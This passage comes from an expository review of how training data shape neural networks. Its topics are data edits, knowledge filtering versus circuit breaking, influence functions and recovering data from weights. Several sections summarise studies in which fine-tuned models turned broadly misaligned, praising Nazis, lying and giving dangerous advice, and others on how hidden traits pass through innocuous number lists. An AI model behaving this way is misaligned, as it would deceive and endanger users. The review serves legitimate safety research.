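Wang and Murfet first tried their method of calculating edits to the data on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Their network was a transformer with two layers, eight heads per layer and 3 million weights. They measured every head's susceptibility to individual tokens in the training text and found a pattern in which the induction circuit contrasted with the rest of the network. The tokens most strongly tied to the circuit came from repeated sequences, such as the second and later appearances of a rare biological term.

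They then trained new networks in which the loss on these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual, with four networks for each weighting. At a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. At higher weights they formed earlier and ended up stronger. Networks with the normal weighting typically had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

Changing the data by setting the weight to 0 prevented induction heads more reliably than the earlier attempts to disrupt or penalize the heads themselves, because it removes the benefit of copying.

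As a side effect, the edit somewhat changed the heads' responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets. It is debatable whether Wang and Murfet edited the data or the loss, because counting a token's loss four times has much the same effect as including the token four times.

### Adding examples on which both rules agree

Wang and Murfet's harder test used the parentheses task, where the training strings fit both the counting rule and the nesting rule. They added only strings that both rules label the same way, excluding strings like `))((` that would settle the choice between the rules.

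Since both rules reach zero loss, the free energy formula favors the one with the lower local learning coefficient, and changing the data can change the coefficients. Using 30 trained networks, Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that, if made more common, would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They found two kinds, and both rules label them false. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one kind, and their running balance is mostly below zero.

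They generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten seeds and ten orders of the data. The score below is the average share of badly nested test strings that the networks rejected, so a network that only counts scores 0 and one that checks nesting perfectly scores 1.

| Added strings | Example | Running balance | Rule they should favor | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
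| None | | | | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | `))(())` | −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, −2 | nesting | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings worked as planned. All 100 networks ended up counting. Wang and Murfet also measured the coefficients on the new data, and found that the coefficients had risen for nesting networks and barely changed for counting networks.

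The almost equal strings moved the score in the intended direction, but not for the expected reason. They were supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting rule. Instead, the coefficient fell for every kind of network, and it fell most for nesting networks, which gave nesting the relative advantage anyway. Wang and Murfet suggest that their equation may not hold for a change in the data this large. Someone who looked only at the retrained networks would have thought the prediction had succeeded, but the success was partial at best, because the networks still accepted about half of the badly nested strings on average.

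The added strings are redundant as a specification, because both candidate rules already gave the right answer for them, but they still changed which rule most networks learned. A reader could not easily have guessed which rule they would favor. `(())))` and `))(())` contain the same six symbols and have the same label, yet adding strings like the first led to counting, while adding strings like the second led to more nesting.

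### Removing knowledge from data or from finished weights

Developers who want a model to lack a particular kind of knowledge can delete the relevant documents and train from scratch, or train on everything and try to suppress the knowledge afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in language models with 6.9 billion weights. They targeted biology knowledge that serves as a harmless stand-in for information about biological weapons.

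The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. The strictest version dropped every document with two or more of them, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The main alternative to filtering was circuit breaking, which trains small additions to a finished model to scramble its activations on dangerous text while preserving them on other text. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods did about equally well. Circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering was slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The second format is a useful check because it stops the model from comparing answer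 lengths, and always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original four-way test.

The methods differed much more after further training. Fine-tuning usually undoes existing safeguards within several hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning the missing subject after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about it. Even fine-tuning on general text from WikiText that isn't specifically about biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

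A plausible explanation is that circuit breaking leaves most of the knowledge in the weights and only blocks access to it. Similarly, if a programmer patches a binary to skip a function, somebody else can remove the patch and restore the function, which would be impossible if the function had never been in the source. This is good evidence that facts should be removed from the training data, though doing so takes a lot of compute because the whole model has to be trained again.

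Deleting documents doesn't prevent a model from using the same information when a prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking impaired this ability, so the methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such passages. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents with false information about the subject. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents still taught them the field's vocabulary and style.

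Filtering also seems to work less well for tendencies than for facts. Earlier studies that removed toxic text from training data sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small subset of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without the deleted text. This fits the results so far, but it remains a hypothesis because the studies used different models and filters.

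### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Adding a narrow set of examples to the training data can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and coauthors fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. In conversations unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

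Betley and coauthors also made two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests. The teaching dataset is the more informative control because its answers contain exactly the same code as the harmful dataset's. Betley and coauthors proposed that the results differed because of what the answers imply about the assistant, since a helpful assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but wouldn't give it to an unsuspecting user.

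The controls look less clean in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. They asked fine-tuned models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. They then repeated the questions with cues from the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string or a note that the answer was for a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

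| Fine-tuning data | Model | Plain questions | Questions with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
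| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | near 0% |

The teaching dataset had a harmful effect on GPT-4.1, but only on prompts that resembled its training data. GPT-4o trained on the same examples and showed hardly any such effect, with 0.3% of its answers misaligned.

A test can easily miss what a model has learned from its training data. In the mixtures, a small share of ordinary chat was enough to make the models look almost normal on plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues got a similar result after fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

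Increasing the share of harmful data didn't always increase the harmful behavior. On average, misaligned answers to questions with cues became more common as the share of insecure code rose, but for some individual questions they peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the differences were too large to attribute to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that halving the bad examples will reduce every bad effect.

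Further training can repair much of the damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But they tested the model with plain questions, without coding cues. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with coding cues, about ten times the rate without them. That rate is low, but the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

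Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction to the training examples that accounts for the bad behavior, so that the model needn't learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The technique reduces misalignment when the instruction is absent. But the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers after innocent instructions, such as being told that it is a truth-seeking AI. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

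Wang and colleagues showed that neither code nor examples of bad answers are necessary to cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice caused broad misalignment in every case, and correct advice didn't. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, although it would be harder for a reader to notice.

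The researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and an automatic grader scored them. In many of the subjects they tried, rewarding inaccurate answers made the model broadly misaligned. There was no set of bad answers to inspect, so someone looking for the cause would have to read the grader's instructions. Karpathy's 2017 list of source materials would not have included those instructions, because it left out the loss.

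The effect also appears in models not made by OpenAI. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores in two GPT and two Qwen models after training on insecure code. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on 13 fine-tuning datasets. Twelve of the datasets had controls with the same prompts but harmless answers, and these controls had almost no effect.

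Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of behavior separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ a lot in what they did wrong. But the researchers trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so some of these differences may come from chance.

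Even the format of the examples matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) converted datasets between advice and code while keeping the content. In one harmless-looking dataset of unpopular tastes, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favorite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Across the models and datasets tested, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

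A careful reader could have seen that the code in the original dataset was insecure and the medical advice wrong, but would have been much less likely to predict that the trained model would praise Nazis. According to Li, Dai and colleagues, Betley and coauthors discovered the effect by accident.

### Number sequences that pass on a preference

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data in which a reader would see no sign of it. Cloud and coauthors described the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction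 about cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The effect depends on the student and teacher having closely matching starting weights. For example, suppose a network has a single adjustable weight, u, which starts at 1, and that its main output is 2u and its side output is 3u. Training the teacher to raise its main output from 2 to 2.4 raises u to 1.2, which also raises its side output from 3 to 3.6. A student that starts at u = 1 and learns only to match the teacher's side output must also move u to 1.2, which raises its main output to 2.4. But if the student's side output were −3u, matching 3.6 would require u = −1.2, and its main output would fall to −2.4.

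The general argument uses gradients. Let Δ be the small change that one step of training on the trait makes to the teacher's weights. The student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. For some unrelated input, let g be the gradient of the output, which gives the effect of each weight on it. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·Δ, the sum of each weight's change times its effect. If the student reduces the squared difference by one step of gradient descent with step size η, its weights change by

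δ = η (g·Δ) g

Comparing this with the teacher's change gives

δ·Δ = η (g·Δ)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since Δ is the direction in which the trait's loss falls fastest, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. This holds whatever the input is about. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs comes partly from that difference and the expression is no longer a square, so the student's step may increase the trait, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

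This guarantee covers only the first small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps may go in a different direction, especially if the teacher has moved far from the starting weights. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on small image classifiers. Each network had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

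The students recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, with results ranging from 26% to 76% across 100 seeds. At about 78% of the steps, the student's update pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity between the update and the direction of better recognition was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

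Kitkana and Arora tested whether this small agreement was the cause by removing from each update the part that helped with digits. Digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the agreement was the cause in these small networks. The method isn't yet a practical defense, because it needs labeled digits to calculate what to remove, and a developer who doesn't suspect a particular trait has no such labels for it.

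*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to explain other features of this experiment. More extra outputs transfer more of the teacher's ability, because each one carries information about a different combination of the network's internal features. Random noise, in which a human reader would find almost no information, also works better than ordinary images, apparently because it activates more of those features.

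Results for large language models are less settled. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model of about 7 billion weights using LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions of change it can contain. A preference for cats came through most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't come through at any rank. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, the effect disappeared.

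The effect also depended on the system prompt. In the wolf experiment, the model named wolves 8.9% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning at rank 32 with Qwen's default system prompt, it named them 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt and 12.9% when tested with none.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion seems too broad, since the digit classifiers were trained without LoRA and the gradient argument doesn't depend on it. Cloud and coauthors also found the effect in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, though Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works. The results from Nief and colleagues do show that a preference passes between open-weight language models much less reliably than the theory might suggest.

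The signal seems to be in the particular lists of numbers and not in the training run. Nief and colleagues found that the seed for generating the lists mattered much more than the seed for fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, although the shuffled lists look no different to a person. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced the preference to a single direction in the teacher's activations. Removing that direction while the teacher wrote its lists eliminated nearly all of the effect, and adding it to a model with no instruction about the trait produced the effect.

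Students may also pick up more than the one preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a teacher that was told its favorite color is emerald, and finds that training on lists from such teachers often makes students more likely to give related answers too. Testing only for the original trait would not detect this.

These lists affect a network only if it starts from particular weights, whereas source code means the same thing to everyone who has the language's definition. A filter that checks only the data's content can therefore miss harmful data. Kitkana and Arora warn that a student model could inherit misalignment from a dataset with no misaligned outputs.

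### Using a model's internals to predict what data will teach

If training data affect a model through its existing structure, it makes sense to use that structure to examine the data. Chen and coauthors introduced an early tool for this, the persona vector, in 2025. They compared a model's activations when it was told to be evil with its activations when it was told to be kind. The difference is a direction, and researchers can measure how far a model's activations lie along it. They found that narrow fine-tuning shifted models broadly along such directions, which could account for emergent misalignment.

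Wang and colleagues searched for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, which split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked out the features that had become more active in misaligned models, then tested each by adding it to the original model or subtracting it from the misaligned ones. Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Its activity sometimes rose before their usual tests found any misaligned answers. This makes the feature useful as an early warning, but a developer has to start the training and monitor the model to get that warning.

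Li, Dai and colleagues used only the model from before fine-tuning to predict which prompts would draw more harmful answers afterward. They recorded its activations on the prompts in the fine-tuning data and averaged them to find the dataset's center. Then they measured how far 822 other prompts were from that center. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the center tended to draw more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship.

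That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li, Dai and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation at each model's best layer. In three of their four datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to be nearer the center, so part of the pattern may reflect how much freedom a prompt leaves for a harmful answer.

A more basic limit is that distance predicts where a dataset will have its effect, but not whether the effect will be harmful. The main measurement uses only the prompts in the fine-tuning data. Betley and coauthors' secure and insecure datasets have the same prompts, so they would have the same center, even though only the insecure one makes models misaligned.

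Their other results cast doubt on screening every dataset against one direction for misalignment. They computed a direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy of the model, trained on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered it to 1.30%. They obtained these directions by averaging activations, so Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature may still work more generally.

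Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, examine the answers as well as the prompts. They study preference data, which pairs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and is used to train the model to make answers like the preferred one more likely. They use a sparse autoencoder to list features of the answers, then run statistical tests to find which features separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This gives developers a list of concepts that the data might teach, which they can review before training.

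The mathematics of preference training explains why unintended concepts get through. With reward r and a setting β that controls how far the model may move from its starting point, the best attainable model satisfies

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the people who compared answers preferred cheerful ones, so that cheerfulness adds 1 to the reward. If β is 1, training multiplies the probability of a cheerful answer relative to an equally good neutral one by about 2.7, even if nobody wanted a cheerful model. Developers can correct this by subtracting a cheerfulness score from the reward or removing the examples in which cheerfulness explains the preference. During training, they can also add an instruction to be cheerful, or push the model's activations toward cheerfulness so that it doesn't have to learn the trait. Only some of these corrections edit the data, which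 again suggests that developers can change what a model learns without editing the data.

To test the corrections, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in 5% of the training examples for Llama-3.1-8B. That was enough to teach the model each trait, and the corrections usually reduced it substantially. Removing individual tokens worked less reliably for traits spread across a whole answer. In this test, the researchers already knew which trait to look for.

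They had no such advantage with Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset. Their analysis suggested that training on it might weaken a model's safeguards, and models trained on Dolci did become easier to jailbreak than they had been before preference training.

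## Tracing behavior to training data, and recovering training data from weights

When a programmer compiles a program for debugging, the compiler records which line of source code each machine instruction came from. If the program crashes, a debugger uses this record to show the line where it happened. A decompiler turns a binary back into readable code that does the same thing, without using this record.

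If training data are source code, neural networks should have counterparts to the debugger and the decompiler. The counterpart to a debugger is training data attribution, which estimates how a model would differ if certain training examples had been left out or had counted for more or less. The counterpart to a decompiler would recover the training data from the weights. Researchers have built versions of both, but training doesn't record which examples produced which weights, as a compiler can record which source lines produced which instructions, and a single example can slightly change almost every weight.

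### Removing one receipt

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is to remove it, retrain and compare the two models. Doing this for each of millions of examples would take millions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) traces them to robust statistics in the 1970s, from which Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

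Let c_i be how much example i counts in training, so that 1 is normal and 0 means removed. Let ℓ_i be the loss on that example and θ the model's weights. Training minimizes the total of all the c_i ℓ_i, and at the minimum the gradients cancel:

Σ c_i ∇ℓ_i(θ) = 0

Changing c_i by a small amount dc adds ∇ℓ_i dc to this sum, so the weights have to move by some dθ to bring it back to zero. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total loss, H (the Hessian), which gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change:

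H dθ + ∇ℓ_i dc = 0, so dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i dc

Removing the example means dc = −1. This isn't a small change, but the method treats it as one:

Δθ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

The effect on an output φ, such as the loss on a test question, is approximately the dot product of φ's gradient and the change in the weights: Δφ ≈ ∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

Suppose the library's clerk wants to estimate the daily rate, θ, from four receipts for 2, 4, 4 and 8 days past the grace period. One of the 4-day receipts is wrong because the desk charged 150 cents instead of 100. With a loss of ½(θ × days − fine)² for each receipt, H is the sum of the squared days, 4 + 16 + 16 + 64 = 100, and the rate that minimizes the total loss is 27 cents a day.

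| Receipt removed | Gradient | Estimated new rate | Rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days, 50 cents | 8 | 27.08 | 27.08 |
| 4 days, 100 cents | 32 | 27.32 | 27.38 |
| 4 days, 150 cents | −168 | 25.32 | 25.00 |
| 8 days, 200 cents | 128 | 28.28 | 30.56 |

The estimates are good for the first three receipts and poor for the last, the 8-day receipt. The mistaken receipt has the largest estimated effect, but retraining shows that removing the 8-day receipt changes the rate more. In this simple model, the true change equals the estimated change divided by 1 − days²/100. The 8-day receipt accounts for 64% of the curvature, so the estimate captures only 36% of its effect. With a hundred copies of each receipt, one 8-day receipt would account for 0.64% of the curvature, and the estimate would be almost exact.

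### Why neural networks strain the formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Developers usually stop training large networks before they reach a minimum, and the loss is flat in some directions. Even the three-weight fines network has a flat direction. The curvature there is zero, so inverting H would require dividing by zero.

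The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite Bae and coauthors, who found in 2022 that such fixes move the estimate away from the effect of leaving out a training example.

Size is another obstacle, since H has 10^18 entries for a network with a billion weights. Methods such as K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the curvature layer by layer, using smaller matrices, while TRAK compresses each example's gradient with random projections. In 2023, Grosse and coauthors used EK-FAC for the first influence-function study of large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team inspected the top-ranked examples and concluded that surface features mattered more than meaning.

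Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting H. As with susceptibilities, they measure a covariance over slightly altered copies of the trained network, in this case between the loss on a training example and the output φ. The influence of example i on φ is then

−Cov(ℓ_i, φ)

For an ordinary model without flat directions, this agrees with the classical formula to a first approximation. In the clerk's case, with a flat prior, the posterior for the rate is a bell curve centered at 27 with variance 1/100. The covariance between the mistaken receipt's loss and the rate is −1.68, so removing the receipt should lower the rate by about 1.68 cents, the same as before.

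Kreer and colleagues tested the method by retraining image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled photographs. It predicted the results about as well as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. On the largest language models they tried, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small number of questions, but they didn't check those scores by retraining. When they retrained a language model with 14 million weights, the method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling altered copies of language models.

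### The average run and the actual run

Anyone who retrains without an example also has to decide whether to keep the same seed. In the parentheses experiment, changing only the seed could change which rule a network learned. If someone removed one string and retrained with a new seed, most of the difference between the two networks might come from the seed.

Biderman and colleagues separate two questions that researchers often confuse. The first is how a model would differ on average if developers removed an example, reshuffled the data and trained again. The second is how that example affected one particular model in the training run that produced it. The answers can differ because data seen late in training have more influence, so an example that happened to come last may have had a large effect in that run but have little effect on average.

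A developer choosing data for the next model needs the first answer, while someone investigating why a released model gave a harmful reply needs the second.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why the second question can have a more exact answer. If a method predicts the output of a retrained model, its expected squared error is

(prediction − average output)² + variance of the output

The variance comes from the randomness of training, so no attribution method can reduce it. If every random choice is fixed, the variance is zero and the output depends only on how much each training example counts. An attribution method could then, in principle, predict the output perfectly.

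Their method, MAGIC, treats the whole training run as one long calculation. Each step takes the current weights and a batch of examples and produces new weights, so the chain rule can carry a derivative backward from the final output through every step. At each step, MAGIC works out how the examples in that batch affected the output, then adds up the contributions. It doesn't need H or assume that training reached a minimum.

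Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by retraining a model many times, each time leaving out a random 1% of the data and keeping everything else fixed, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC is the closest thing to a debugger for neural networks. These results show that the effect of data on a particular model can be predictable even when different seeds give different models.

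The predictions were less accurate when up to 20% of the data was removed, for the same reason that the clerk's estimate failed for the 8-day receipt. The tests removed examples at random, but a person debugging a model would want to remove the most influential examples together, and their combined effect may be harder to predict.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts mustn't drastically change its effect. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't account for the data in those steps. That data may be important, since networks can be especially sensitive early in training.

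Explaining each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to explain many outputs in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*. One backward pass can measure how the training data affect a weighted sum of several outputs, so they choose a few informative sums and use them to estimate the effects on each output. Their largest test was on a language model with 92 million weights.

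### Finding the documents behind a language model's answer

For much larger models, researchers still rely on approximate influence functions. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The main obstacle was storing a gradient for every example. The researchers compressed each layer's gradient into a table and stored that table as the product of two thin ones. In the most compressed version, a 100-by-100 table is stored as 200 numbers instead of 10,000. Researchers can then trace new outputs to training examples without recomputing all the training gradients.

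It is harder to establish whether the scores are right. *LoRIF* compared its scores with the results of retraining GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. Even modest checks take a lot of computation. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution on cases where they knew what it should find. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. When only the model trained on the full data got a question right, attribution should have pointed to the sentences missing from the other model's data.

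On average it did, but the results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples contained the pattern. The best figure was 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", and 35% for facts. These rankings compared influence on a right answer with influence on a wrong one, so they required knowing which answer was right. An ordinary keyword search found reflexives perfectly, since the sentences contain words like "himself", but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests.

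Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "his" and "himself" go with "boy". In the top results for facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19% mentioned both.

Removing the supporting sentences also left most of the correct answers intact. The published figures imply that the model trained on all of Wikipedia got about 660 of the facts with enough support in the text right. The model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of those right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can guess a likely answer without having been trained on the fact. The filtered model also correctly answered some questions that the full model got wrong. Without sentences about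 Warsaw, for example, it no longer confused Warsaw with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. Someone debugging a program can assume that every instruction came from somewhere in the source, but a language model's correct answer may not come from any particular sentence.

Attribution also gets harder when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, to a language model with 4 billion weights. When one document taught each fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. For EK-FAC, the figure fell from 70% to 45%.

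Part of the cause lies in the usual loss for language models, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient is

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the gradient on the right, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the score. Yu and colleagues used the gradient without this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with misleading documents mixed in, this raised the share of correct documents found from 1% to 100%.

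However, this test measures whether a method finds every document that states a fact, while attribution is defined by what would happen if someone deleted a document. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them would probably change almost nothing, so a low score for each could be a correct estimate. Finding all 50 is closer to what a debugger does. Yu and colleagues also retrained models on a separate benchmark of facts, where changing the loss improved the results of all three methods they tried.

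Deleting the documents ranked as most influential on an unwanted behavior can be a poor way to fix a model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, describe a 2025 study in which Coalson and coauthors tried to make a small language model less toxic. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The scores were high for toxic passages, but also for common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Correcting for this and penalizing about 2% of the tokens during training cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. In this study, targeting a few words in context therefore worked better than removing whole documents.

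Matlin and colleagues also warn that the examples that helped most in the past may not be the best ones to add next, because once a model has learned what an example teaches, more of the same may do little. They want researchers to use attribution to find general properties of useful data, then test whether selecting for those properties beats less compute-intensive methods when total compute is equal.

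Tracing behavior to training data is harder still in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples. Nautiyal (*Which Rollout Taught It That?*, 2026) planted a known behavior in a language model with 1.5 billion weights and tried to identify the training steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, without considering the behavior, worked at least as well as the best targeted method on two of three seeds. Good attribution scores may therefore only show which steps changed the model most.

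### Recovering data from weights

No method could recover the exact training data from the weights in every case, because different datasets can produce the same weights. The clerk's rate of 27 cents could come from four receipts with one mistake, or from any number of correct receipts at a library that charges 27 cents. A decompiler has the same problem, since many source programs compile to the same binary, and its users settle for code that does the same job.

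Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) pursue a similar goal in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. Many developers publish a model's weights before and after fine-tuning but keep the fine-tuning data secret. The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction the secret data moved the model. Morris and colleagues search a large collection of public text for examples whose gradients, added together, would move the original model in the same direction. For classification tasks, they use the fine-tuned model to label the text.

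They tested this with GPT-2 medium fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. The method selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real fine-tuning data. The table shows the accuracy of new models trained on different data.

| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
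| IMDB, positive or negative reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

The fine-tuned model labeled the random passages too, so the improvement comes from using the weights to select passages. The improvement is large for news topics, but on the other two tasks the selected data fell well short of the real data.

The substitutes needn't resemble the originals. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, the selected text reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.31 to 2.30, compared with 2.01 for the real data. But by the researchers' measures of vocabulary and meaning, the selected text was hardly any closer to the real data than random text was. They suggest this is because the public collection was already very similar to the real data. The method recovered text that produced part of the same improvement, but it didn't show what the developers had written or why.

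Fine-tuning data is probably easier to recover than the much larger pretraining data. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may take up less than 1 gigabyte, so the weights have room for a lot of detail about it. Morris and colleagues also mixed real fine-tuning examples into the public collection. As the share of real examples rose, the selected data became more like the original data and trained better models. Random selection would also produce some of that improvement, but the result suggests that someone might be able to pick out leaked data.

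### Traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations

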